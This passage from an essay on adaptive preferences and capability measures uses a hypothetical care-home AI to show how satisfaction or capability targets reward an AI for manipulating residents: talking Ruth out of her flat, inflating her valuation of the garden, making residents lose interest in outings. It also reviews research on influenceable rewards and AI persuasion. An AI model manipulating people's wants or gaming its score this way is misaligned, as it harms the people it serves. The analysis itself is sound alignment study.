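If lost options can lower people's expectations, new options might raise them, and satisfaction could fall while opportunities grow. American women may be an example. Stevenson and Wolfers (2009), in *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness*, studied a national survey that has asked Americans since 1972 whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Over that period women's wages rose relative to men's, women overtook men in education, and they gained far more control over whether and when to have children. Yet women, who were 4 percentage points more likely than men to say they were very happy in 1972, were 1 point less likely in 2006.

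Women's happiness fell by about 0.10 and men's rose by about 0.03 on an index where happiness has a standard deviation of 1 across individuals. Stevenson and Wolfers calculate that the combined shift is comparable to the effect of unemployment rising by 8.5 percentage points. The decline appeared among mothers with and without jobs, among married and divorced women, and at every level of education. Black women were an exception. Their happiness rose strongly, as did Black men's, in the decades after the civil rights movement widened their opportunities, so more options don't have to make people less happy.

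Later work suggests the effect is smaller. Kaiser, Muggleton and colleagues (2025), in *Two paradoxes in women's well-being*, extended the American data to 2022 and found no statistically significant gap between men and women in any single year. Taking all the years together, they found a slight relative decline for women, mainly between the 1970s and the early 2000s, but judged the evidence for it weaker than people commonly believe. But Blanchflower and Bryson (2024), in *The Female Happiness Paradox*, found that men have reported more happiness and life satisfaction than women in recent years, including before the pandemic.

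Stevenson and Wolfers don't claim to know the cause. Women may have begun to compare themselves with men instead of with other women, or to expect more than society was ready to give them. If so, a woman in 2006 could have a better life than her mother had in 1972 and still rate it lower. But Kaiser and colleagues note that rising expectations can't easily explain why women's mental health and physical pain have also worsened relative to men's. Time-use surveys show that women's total hours of work fell, which doesn't fit the popular theory that they took on paid jobs and kept all the housework. However, those surveys don't measure the mental work of running a household, such as remembering dentist's appointments.

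The lesson for an AI depends on which explanation is true. If women's expectations rose, an AI that maximized their reported happiness in 1972 would have had a reason to keep them from expecting more. If their lives became harder in ways that wages and degrees don't show, their answers about happiness were evidence of a problem that a list of new opportunities would not have shown. That evidence is useful even if the AI isn't told to maximize reported happiness.

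### Objections to the concept

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that the idea of adaptive preferences adds nothing to what theories of welfare can already explain. An objective list theory implies that the woman who is content with hunger is badly off because health is on the list, wherever her contentment came from. On a desire theory, she is badly off if food would serve other things she wants, such as seeing her children grow up. If she wants nothing that food would help with, she is not missing anything, and calling her preference adaptive merely expresses our discomfort with that result. And we don't usually distrust a preference just because circumstances shaped it. For example, we don't think a man of seventy needs help because he has adapted to his age and no longer wants to be a professional footballer.

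This seems right about what welfare is, but the concept is still useful for weighing evidence about what people want. If Ruth has had no way to get out for five years, her saying she doesn't want to is weaker evidence of what she would choose with a lift than the same statement from a resident who goes out whenever she likes. An AI that treated the two statements alike would be reasoning badly, whichever theory of welfare is correct.

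Preferences also change over time, which raises a different difficulty. Suppose a pianist loses the use of one hand and over the years becomes a devoted gardener. Before the accident he would have rated a life of music at 9 and a life of gardening at 4. Now he rates music at 5 and gardening at 8. A surgeon offers to restore his hand, but he would have to give up the garden to recover. The operation is good for him by his earlier preferences but bad by his present ones. Calling his love of gardening adaptive doesn't help, because we would still have to decide whether his earlier preferences should overrule his present ones. Under Khader's definition we would leave him alone, since gardening is compatible with basic flourishing. But that definition relies on a view of what flourishing is, which desire theorists had hoped to do without.

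The most serious objection is that people can use the label to dismiss what others say about their own lives. Begon reports growing evidence that disabled people rate their welfare no lower than others do, and sometimes higher. This seems to conflict with the British figures, though those covered only people too disabled to work. Many disabled people also refuse cures and reject the idea that their lives are inherently worse. Non-disabled people who regard disability as a tragedy can explain all this away by saying that disabled people have adapted. They can then treat any happiness a disabled person reports as further evidence of adaptation, so nothing she says about her life can count against their view. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns that the concept, when misapplied, "can simply entrench pre-existing biases".

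Khader identifies three errors that outsiders tend to make. They mistake an external obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off the person is making, or fail to recognize a way of flourishing unlike their own. An AI could make any of these errors about Ruth. She may stay in on Thursdays because the taxi costs £30, because Thursday is when her sister telephones, or because she likes a quiet life.

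Begon doesn't want to abandon the concept of adaptive preferences, because a society that takes all contentment at face value will leave oppressed people without redress. She proposes asking what each preference is unreliable *about*. A person may be a good judge of her own well-being but a poor guide to what others owe her, or the reverse. Ruth can be right that she is happy without a ramp at the front door, and the owners may still have to build one. The distinction suits an AI because it lets the system accept what people say about their lives without treating their contentment as a reason to give them less.

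### Who sets the weights?

A capability score records that Ruth can't get out, however little she minds. But somebody has to decide which capabilities count and how much weight each gets, and Robeyns argues that adaptation can affect those decisions. If a group chooses its own list and its members grew up with low aspirations, they may leave off things they believe are unattainable, even if social change could make them attainable.

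Robeyns writes about which items go on the list, but the same problem can affect the weights. Suppose the care home's AI can pay either for the lift, so that 30 residents can go out, or for a new kitchen rota, so that all 100 can choose when they eat. It asks residents to rate how much each freedom matters from 0 to 10, uses the ratings as weights, and multiplies each weight by the number of residents who would gain that freedom.

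| Who sets the weights | Going out | Choosing mealtimes | Value of the lift | Value of the rota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who have been indoors for years | 2 | 4 | 60 | 400 |
| Residents who arrived this month | 8 | 2 | 240 | 200 |

With the long-term residents' weights, the AI again leaves the minibus as it is, but the error is easier to find than under the hedonic target. The owners can read in the AI's records that 30 people are unable to go out, and they can question the weight of 2. They couldn't learn either fact from an average happiness of 6.9.

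Adaptation can also affect how people use their capabilities. In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns describes a person who has a real option but believes that it isn't open to her, or isn't for people like her. Under a capability target, the option counts in full and her refusal counts as a free choice. Tania Burchardt found signs of this kind of adaptation in a study of British people born in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. An AI that scored only the opportunity would not distinguish a child who left school because she wanted to work from one who left because nobody in her family had ever stayed.

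Experts could set the weights instead, but this invites the charge of paternalism that Briggs's critic raised. People would still be free to turn an option down, though the notes from Pomona College point out that people with deformed preferences will go on choosing by them. When money is short, experts can also impose their values through the budget, even if everyone is free to say no. If they give going out a weight of 8 and the money goes to the minibus, nobody has to board it, but residents who would have preferred the new mealtimes don't get them.

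Robeyns doesn't offer one solution for every case, but in small projects she favours deliberation, as in Ina Conradie's work with women in a South African township. Khader describes how a practitioner could deliberate with a group that seems to have adaptive preferences. The practitioner first talks with its members to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the practitioner still suspects that the preferences are adaptive, they and the group look for a way to change things together. This gives the people concerned a chance to show that the practitioner is wrong, which they don't have when experts work alone.

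For large surveys, Robeyns suggests checking whether preferences differ systematically by class, caste or gender, as Burchardt did. If poor children consistently want less schooling than rich ones, something other than individual taste is probably influencing their preferences. This check can detect the problem, but it doesn't always allow researchers to "launder" the data and recover what the children would have wanted.

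The care home could do better than either, because it can let residents try things before they set the weights. The owners could hire an accessible van for two months, take every willing resident on several outings, and then ask again. If the long-term residents raise the weight on going out from 2 to 7, their earlier answer reflected a lack of transport. If they leave it at 2, the owners have much better grounds for accepting it. The owners could also guarantee everyone food, medical care and a way out of the building whatever weights the residents choose, since, as Khader notes, people from different cultures agree more about basic flourishing than about the rest of a good life.

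A trial of this kind works for outings but not for schooling, because nobody can find out in two months what it is like to have had an education. The results also depend on who runs the trial. An AI whose score uses the residents' weights benefits if they come to care most about whatever is cheapest to provide, so the owners shouldn't let it choose the van, the weather for the outings or the wording of the questions.

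## An AI that can change what people want

Elster and Sen wrote about people whose circumstances lead them to want less, without anyone intending it. An AI that scores Ruth's satisfaction and talks to her every day could cause the same change deliberately, because her score can rise when she wants less as well as when she has more. Advertisers and therapists also change what people want, but the AI can move Ruth to a different table at dinner, which an advertiser can't do, and it gets a rating from her every evening that shows which remark worked, which a therapist doesn't.

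### When the reward function moves

AI researchers usually model this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and chooses an action, the world changes, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it stays fixed.

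*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function can change. The model includes her cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can alter the cognitive state as well as the world. How much an event is worth therefore depends on her cognitive state when she judges it.

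In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them and rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them:

total = R_θ0(step 1) + R_θ1(step 2) + R_θ2(step 3) + …

The first two ratings cancel out and the AI gains from the third step on, so its best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert Bob. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him such things, even if he became a believer, while the converted Bob wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best according to every possible Bob.

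A single reward function that treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the world doesn't help, because whoever writes it still has to decide how highly to score an outcome in which someone is content but believes in conspiracy theories.

### Ruth's flat

Suppose Ruth wants to leave the care home for a flat of her own, and the AI has a year to work with. It can leave her alone. It can help her, which means six months of hard preparation followed by six months in the flat. Or it can talk her out of the idea. For two months it mentions falls and lonely evenings and seats her beside residents who love the home, and for the remaining ten months she no longer wants to go. Her rating of a month depends on which Ruth is doing the rating:

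| A month spent | Ruth who wants the flat | Ruth who has settled |
|---|---|---|
| In the home, left alone | 4 | 8 |
| Preparing to move | 3 | 3 |
| In the flat | 9 | 6 |
| Listening to the AI talk her out of it | 3 | 8 |

If the AI adds up the ratings Ruth gives at the time, leaving her alone scores 12 × 4 = 48, helping her scores 6 × 3 + 6 × 9 = 72, and talking her out of it scores 2 × 3 + 10 × 8 = 86. She rates the flat higher than she ever rates the home, but lowering her ambitions still scores 14 points more than helping her because it takes two months instead of six.

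The owners could fix this by having the AI look further ahead if it were certain to find her a flat. The two plans would tie at 198 points over 26 months, and helping her would be better over any longer period. But if there is a 25% chance that the AI fails and she stays in the home at 4 points a month, the expected value of a month after the preparation falls to 7.75. That is less than the 8 she reports once she has settled, so no period is long enough to make helping her the better plan. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for simple cases in which nothing depends on chance and the change in the person is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average she could have without it, an AI that maximizes her ratings over a long enough period will change her.

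Talking someone out of an ambition isn't always wrong. If Ruth had a 5% chance of getting a flat, a good friend might advise her to let the idea go. The friend would give different advice if the flat were merely slow to arrange, but the AI's score rewards it for discouraging her in both cases. A hedonist who takes her ratings of 8 as sincere has to prefer the AI's plan for the year even if Ruth could certainly have had the flat.

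### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ on which cognitive state should be used to judge the AI's actions. The table applies all eight to Ruth, assuming she will keep wanting the flat unless the AI talks her out of it.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth as she is each month | Talks her out of it |
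| Final reward | Ruth as she is at the end of the year | Talks her out of it |
| Initial reward | Ruth as she is at the start | Helps her |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth as she would have been without the AI | Helps her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth each month, but the AI must leave her wants as they would have been without it | Helps her, if preparing doesn't change what she wants |
| Myopic reward | Ruth this month, ignoring later months | Leaves her alone |
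| Privileged reward | Whichever Ruth the owners declare correct | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Ruth she could become | Leaves her alone |

Final reward gives the AI even more freedom to influence Ruth than real-time reward does. The settled Ruth looks back on the whole year and scores every month 8, including the two months of persuasion, for a total of 12 × 8 = 96. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human preferences resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may already have influenced them.

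Initial reward judges an AI by the preferences a person started with, so the AI gains nothing by changing the standard. This works for Ruth as she is now. But if she had been content in the home when the AI learned her preferences, it would have had reason to keep her there, and to talk her back into staying if she later began to want a flat. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Initial reward can even make an AI change people against their later wishes. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

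Natural shifts reward allows for changes in people that would happen without the AI. It works badly for people whose circumstances would have worn them down. Suppose that, without the AI, Ruth would have given up on the flat after six months. The reward then scores the second half of the year by what her settled self wants, whatever the AI does. Leaving her alone scores 6 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 72, and helping her scores 6 × 3 + 6 × 6 = 54, so the AI leaves her where she is.

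Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD themselves, to allow only influence that is clearly good. The AI may follow a plan only if the person would judge it at least as good as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Among those plans, it looks for one that can't be made better as judged in one state without making it worse as judged in another. Talking Ruth out of the flat fails, because the Ruth who wants it gives that plan 46 and inaction 48. Helping her move also fails, because the settled Ruth gives a year of preparing and moving 54 and staying put 96. Her objection stops the AI from helping Ruth as she is now, even though the settled Ruth will never exist unless the AI creates her.

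Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either invite unwanted influence or are so cautious that the AI often does nothing. They use small invented cases, which show that each notion can fail but not how often it would, and which don't rule out a ninth notion that succeeds. But they also assume that the AI knows exactly what the person would want in every cognitive state, so learning more about Ruth wouldn't remove the failures.

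Carroll and colleagues also point out that the numbers alone can't determine which influence is legitimate. If the numbers in Bob's case stayed the same, but the AI were coaxing a depressed man into physiotherapy that he hates at first and later values, most people would now want it to go ahead. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

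### How far current systems can move people

In Ruth's example, two months of talk are enough to change what she wants. The best evidence on how realistic this is comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

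Other researchers have studied persuasion in settings similar to the open conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally, using 18,978 text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their advantage came from saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

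AI also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this persuasive effect wears off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in such studies has not shown up in the real world.

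The AI's calculation about Ruth changes if her wish for the flat can return. Suppose it returns after three settled months, which she rates at 8, and the AI has to spend another month talking her out of it, which she rates at 3. Her long-run average is then (3 + 3 × 8) / 4 = 6.75, and looking for the flat is now the better plan, even with a 25% chance of failure. An AI has less reason to change what people want if the change is brief, unless it can renew the change in less time or with less unhappiness.

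All this is indirect evidence about what people want from life. Someone's opinion on an economic policy may rest on a few facts, which 37 new claims can easily outweigh, but Ruth's wish for her own front door rests on decades of having had one. People may hold such wishes much more firmly than their views on taxation, in which case the experiments overstate how much an AI could change what she wants.

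The experiments may also understate how much an AI can change what people want. Their chatbots could only talk to people, while the care home's AI decides who sits with Ruth and whether the minibus runs. The surveys of disabled people suggest that living in changed conditions can alter how satisfied someone is, even if nobody tries to persuade them. The researchers also chose in advance which opinion the AI should change, whereas an AI scored on satisfaction could try a hundred small changes in what Ruth wants and keep whichever proved easiest. A direct test would follow people for a year or more and ask what they hope to do with their lives and whether they are still doing anything about it.

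### What a capability target rewards

If the AI's target is capabilities, persuading Ruth to give up on the flat doesn't raise its score, because she still can't live there. It has to find her a flat to raise the score. This is an advantage over the hedonic target, but it depends on how the owners weight the options.

Suppose the AI weights each option by how much Ruth values it, from 0 to 10. She can already choose her mealtimes, which she values at 4, and use the garden, which she values at 5. She values the flat at 9 but can't have it. If the score is the sum of the weights of the options she has, it is 9, and criticizing the flat to her won't change it. But the AI can raise the score to 13 by praising the garden until she values it at 9, without giving her anything new.

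The owners might object that a resident who rates everything highly shouldn't count for more than one who gives lower ratings. So they score the share of what she values that she is able to have. Ruth starts with 9 out of 18, or 50%. If the AI now persuades her that the flat is worth only 2, her score rises to 9 out of 11, or 82%. The change was meant to treat residents fairly, but it again rewards the AI for lowering Ruth's ambitions.

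An AI can also gain by making people easier to serve, even if every option has a fixed weight. Suppose 30 residents want to go out on Thursday and the minibus has 12 seats, so 18 have to stay behind. If the AI persuades 20 of the 30 to lose interest, ten go and two seats stay empty. Any one of the other 20 could have had a seat by asking, but there was room for only two of them. A score that checks residents one at a time would record that all 30 were able to go out. To catch this, the owners would have to ask how many residents could use the option on the same day.

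The weights are easier to protect, because the owners could take them from residents of other homes, whom this AI never talks to. Those people may care about different things from Ruth, but the AI can't make its own work easier by changing their minds. A hedonic target can't be protected this way, because nobody can measure Ruth's happiness by asking other people how happy they are. The owners also can't judge this December by what Ruth wanted last January. That would show whether her old wishes had come true, but the target is supposed to score how she feels now.

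### Limits on influence

The owners could limit how far the AI may change anyone, instead of choosing a judge it can't corrupt. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only through policies that respect her "meta-preferences", which are her preferences about how her own preferences may change. Ruth might be happy for the AI to interest her in chess but unwilling to let it talk her out of leaving.

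Kanwal and Tran suggest five such limits:

- The AI should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- The AI should shift her preferences only so far and so fast.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on how far preferences may shift applies to the total shift over time. At each step the AI compares what the person is expected to want under its policy with what she would have wanted under some baseline, and the sum of these gaps must not exceed a fixed amount. Suppose Ruth's wish for the flat would have stayed at 9 all year, but the AI's persuasion lowers it to 5.5 after one month and to 2 after the second, where it stays. The gaps add up to 3.5 + 11 × 7 = 80.5. If the owners allow a total of 12 for the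 year, the AI can keep her wish one point below where it would have been, but it can't talk her out of the flat.

This is less rigid than ParetoUD, which Kanwal and Tran criticize because doing nothing always passes its test. It also treats some influence as normal, which seems right for anything that talks to people every day. But the budget measures distance from a baseline, so what counts as influence depends on the baseline chosen. If Ruth would have lost hope in a badly run home, an AI that leaves her hopeless uses none of its budget, while one that revives her hopes uses it up. Kanwal and Tran recognize this difficulty and say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing path reflects harm such as discrimination or addiction.

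The limit on false beliefs would stop the AI from exaggerating the risk of a fall. It would do less to stop the AI from telling Ruth the exact risk every morning. She would believe nothing false, but she might think about falling far more. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The morning reminders count as persuasion under this definition, but Ruth may still end up wanting less because that was convenient for the AI.

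Looking back is an even weaker safeguard. In Kanwal and Tran's formal version, the person judges what happened by the preferences she has at the end. Final reward works the same way, and the settled Ruth would approve of everything the AI did to her. The budget has to keep the Ruth who looks back close to the one who started, so its size matters a great deal, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify it.

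If Ruth sets the budget herself, the AI has a reason to influence that decision first. It could encourage her to think of herself as an open-minded person who welcomes a challenge, and then ask whether she would like to relax her limits. A further rule about how far it may influence her choice of limits would have the same problem, since she could come to want that rule relaxed too. Fixing her limits permanently on the day she arrives would prevent this, but it could trap her, because one day's decision would bind her for the rest of her life. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later wants it to order her a burger.

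The owners could let Ruth tighten her limits at any time, but require a month's wait and a talk with someone outside the home, whom the AI doesn't brief, before she loosens them. Evidence from GPT-4o suggests that more than half the effect of a persuasive conversation would be gone by the end of that month. But an AI that talks to her every day could keep renewing the effect, so the owners would also have to stop it from discussing the limits with her until she had decided.

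## Capability sets and the problem of ranking them

The capability scores considered so far added up the weights of Ruth's options, which is only one way to turn a set of options into a number. An AI with a capability target has to work out which lives are open to her, and then judge whether a change to that set is an improvement. Sen gave a formal account of the first step. Economists have proposed many measures for the second, and most of them lead to very bad results when an AI maximizes them.

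### From a library card to a set of possible lives

Sen's account is mathematical, and *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) restates it for people who design AI systems. One of the paper's examples is whether an older woman can read books of her choice. Suppose her name is Ruth and the nearest library is two miles away.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| x | A bundle of resources, chosen from the set X of bundles she can get | £10 a week, which she can exchange for a taxi ride or a café lunch |
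| c | Her personal characteristics | She reads English and sees well, but can't walk |
| s | The conditions of her society | The library lends free of charge but doesn't deliver |
| f | A way of using resources, chosen from the set F of ways open to her | Reading a book, or propping a door open with it |
| b | The combination of functionings that results | Reading a novel she chose, and not seeing her sister |

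Each choice of a bundle and a way of using it produces one combination, b = f(x; s, c). Her capability set, Q, contains every combination she can reach:

Q = { f(x; s, c) : x in X, f in F }

A taxi to the library costs Ruth £10, and so does a café lunch with her sister. Q therefore contains a week with a new novel, a week with a lunch and a week with neither, but no week with both. If the AI gives her another £10, it changes X, and Q then includes a week with both. If it persuades the library to deliver, it changes s, with the same result. London and Heidari regard the choice between such remedies as an ethical question, which an AI would skip if it simply picked the cheapest.

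If Ruth's sight fails, every week in which she reads a printed novel drops out of Q, even though she has the same money and the library still delivers. An AI that only counted deliveries would not detect this loss. London and Heidari also treat information as a resource. If nobody has told Ruth that the library delivers, she can't yet get the books, so an AI that controls what she hears can shrink her set by withholding information.

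### Minimum thresholds and life plans

Some of the combinations in Q may be dreadful, so London and Heidari add a minimum based on Nussbaum's ten central capabilities: staying alive; being healthy; being secure in one's own body; using one's senses, imagination and thought; having emotions; reasoning about how to live; affiliation with other people; contact with animals and nature; playing; and having some say over one's surroundings. In their model, a function r rates each combination on all ten, and a vector θ gives the minimum acceptable level of each. The combinations that reach every minimum make up a smaller set, Q\*, which London and Heidari call the person's real freedom.

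Everyone is entitled to a Q\* with at least one member. This is more demanding than checking each of the ten capabilities separately. Ruth might pass the checks for health and affiliation because she can see either a doctor or her sister on Tuesdays, yet have no week in which she can see both. A surplus of play also can't make up for poor health.

The thresholds depend on a person's characteristics, because someone with a profound disability may be unable to reach some levels whatever anyone does. This is reasonable, but it lets an AI that writes the medical notes lower the standard it has to meet.

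What Ruth wants from life plays no part in Q\*. For that, London and Heidari use a function v, which rates each combination on each of her considered goals. They keep v apart from her passing wants, and they don't add the ratings together, since she may not think that reading and family can be measured on a single scale. Suppose those are her two goals:

| Ruth's week | Reading | Family |
|---|---|---|
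| Taxi to the library | 8 | 3 |
| Lunch with her sister | 2 | 8 |
| Television in the lounge | 2 | 3 |

The week of television is no better than the others on either goal and worse on one, so it is ruled out. Neither of the remaining two is better than the other on both goals. These two are her maximal life plans, and it is up to her to choose between them.

London and Heidari then set two conditions for an acceptable interaction between an AI and a person. First, if Q\* had a member before the interaction, it must still have one afterwards. Second, for each maximal life plan she had before, she must still have a plan at least as good on every goal. If the AI cancels the taxi account and installs forty television channels, it breaks the second condition, because none of her remaining plans scores 8 for reading.

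A beneficial system has to do more than meet these conditions. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only serves passing wants, as when a smart speaker saves someone from picking up a phone. They call it meaningful if it improves a person's access to the basic capabilities or her best life plans. Library deliveries would be a meaningful benefit, since they give Ruth a week that scores 8 on both goals.

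They leave very little room for overriding a person's choice. Their example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off it. The friend may do this only if the friend knows what the man would choose if he were thinking clearly, the man is missing some fact, there is no way to tell him in time, and the remedy is no worse than the mistake. An AI that can speak to Ruth at any moment will rarely meet the third condition.

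London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists. They don't currently intend it to become software that checks an AI's compliance automatically, and they warn against that use, expecting serious ethical and technical difficulties.

Ruth's case suggests some of those difficulties. A program would need information on how every possible week serves each of her goals. Those goals would also have to stay the same, since v is fixed in the model. If the AI talked Ruth out of caring about books, cancelling the taxi would no longer break the second condition.

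The model also leaves open whose interests come first when they conflict. Suppose the AI moves the minibus from Thursday to Friday. Thirty residents can now get to the market, but one loses her chess club. If the club was part of her best life plan and nothing replaces it, the second condition forbids the change. An AI that had to satisfy this condition for all 100 residents could hardly reallocate anything.

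### How three axioms lead to counting

An AI choosing between thousands of possible timetables needs to compare capability sets that London and Heidari's tests leave unranked. The comparison is easy if Ruth can do everything she could do before and something else as well, because she then has at least as much freedom. But most changes add some options and remove others.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms that they considered plausible:

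1. Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. If you add the same new option to two sets, whichever offered more freedom before still does, and the same is true if you take a shared option away from both.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three conditions. Under that ranking, set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A has at least as many options.

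Drinks can illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {tea} ties with {juice}. By the third, adding coffee to both makes {tea, coffee} tie with {juice, coffee}. In the same way, {coffee} ties with {water}, so adding juice to both makes {juice, coffee} tie with {juice, water}. Therefore {tea, coffee} ties with {juice, water}, although they have no drink in common. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size tie. For sets of different sizes, the proof starts with the second axiom, by which {tea, coffee} beats {tea}. Adding juice to both makes {tea, coffee, juice} beat {tea, juice}. Since sets of the same size tie, any three drinks beat any two, and the same reasoning shows that any larger set beats any smaller one.

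Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Their theorem is useful because anyone who rejects counting now has to say which axiom is wrong.

Sen, in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, replied to them in the same issue of the journal. He rejects the first axiom, and has illustrated why with two ways of getting home from the office. In one case he may only walk normally, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. Each set has one option, so by the first axiom he is equally free in both, which he finds absurd because he wants to walk. The second axiom has a similar problem, because permission to hop adds nothing worth having for somebody who can already walk.

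The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had found a related contradiction in 1982. Suppose adding an option increases freedom if some reasonable person would like it best, and otherwise makes no difference. Then {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, because walking is a valuable addition, and the same freedom as {walk}, because hopping is not. But by the first axiom {walk} and {hop} offer equal freedom, so {walk, hop} would have to offer both more freedom than {hop} and the same amount.

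Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, confirms that the first axiom is responsible by relaxing the other two. He assumes only that a second option never reduces freedom, and he drops the half of the third axiom about taking options away. The only rankings that satisfy these weaker axioms count options up to some limit. With a limit of three, an AI would have no reason to offer a fourth yoghurt, but three yoghurts would still be as good as any other three things Ruth could do.

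Foster adds that counting options is hard to criticize if we know nothing about them except that they differ. That condition doesn't hold in the care home, where Ruth and the AI both know a great deal about her options. Foster's point still makes counting tempting to a designer who doesn't want to impose a view of the good life. A similar reluctance lies behind empowerment, a machine-learning measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

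### The same four Thursdays under rival rankings

Suppose the AI can arrange Ruth's Thursdays in four ways. Given her present tastes, she would rate lunch with her sister at 9, the library at 5, the garden at 4 and bingo at 2.

| What she can choose from | Count | Best option | Flexibility | Kinds of option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch with her sister | 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 1 |
| Library, garden | 2 | 5 | 5.8 | 2 |
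| Lunch with her sister, library, garden | 3 | 9 | 8.2 | 3 |
| Bingo in any of four rooms | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Ranking capability sets by the number of options they contain puts the bingo first. An AI told to maximize that number would add whichever options took the fewest resources, and opening another bingo room takes fewer than arranging a trip to the library.

The second column scores each set by the option Ruth would like best. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) sets out a result by the economist David Kreps showing what this ranking assumes. Besides being complete and consistent, the ranking must meet only one condition: if set A is at least as good as set B, adding all of B's options to A leaves A's ranking unchanged.

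This column gives lunch with her sister the same score whether or not Ruth could have gone elsewhere. An AI could therefore predict that she will choose the lunch, drive her there and remove all her other options without lowering its score. The score would measure how well the outcome satisfies her preferences, so the capability target would have become a preference-satisfaction target. If the AI also inferred her preferences from how satisfied each option makes her, the target would again be hedonic.

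Sen's contrast between fasting and starving disappears too. If a woman wants to fast, removing all the food leaves her best option untouched. London and Heidari's second condition has the same weakness, because it protects only her best life plans. Their first condition would stop the AI from removing the food, since without food she could not reach the minimum for bodily health.

Foster mentions rankings that combine quality with quantity, including one that compares the best options first and breaks ties by the number of options. This ranking correctly puts the three-option Thursday above the lunch alone. But once the AI has arranged the best option it can, it can raise its score only by adding more options of any quality, so it will still open the bingo rooms.

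Kreps offered a better reason to value options that a person doesn't choose, which is that she may not know today what she will want on Thursday. His model works out the best option for each set of tastes she might have, and averages the results by how likely those tastes are:

V(A) = Σ p(t) × (value of the best option in A, given tastes t)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Ruth will keep her present tastes and a 40% chance that she will want a quiet day. On a quiet day she would rate the library at 7, the garden at 6, and lunch or bingo at 2. The three-option Thursday is then worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.2, while the lunch alone is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2. The library adds 2 even though she will probably not use it. The garden adds nothing here because she rates the library higher in both cases. Three more bingo rooms add nothing to the first.

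This is the most sensible column in the table, but its flaw is that the AI has less reason to give Ruth options as it gets better at predicting what she will want. The library adds 2 points to the lunch because the AI is unsure what she will want. If the AI becomes 99% sure that she will want the lunch, the library adds only 0.05 points, and a small saving would justify cancelling the library option. An AI that can influence her mood can also make its predictions come true.

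The last column counts kinds of option. Ryan describes a rule from 2000, also by Pattanaik and Xu, that sorts a set into as few groups as possible and then counts them. All the options in a group must be similar to one another. The four bingo rooms form one group, and so would forty flavours of yoghurt. But a bad kind of option still counts as much as a good kind. An AI could match the score of the three-option Thursday by letting Ruth sweep the car park, count ceiling tiles or watch the boiler. Somebody also has to define similarity, and an AI would score higher under a definition that treats bingo and quizzes as dissimilar.

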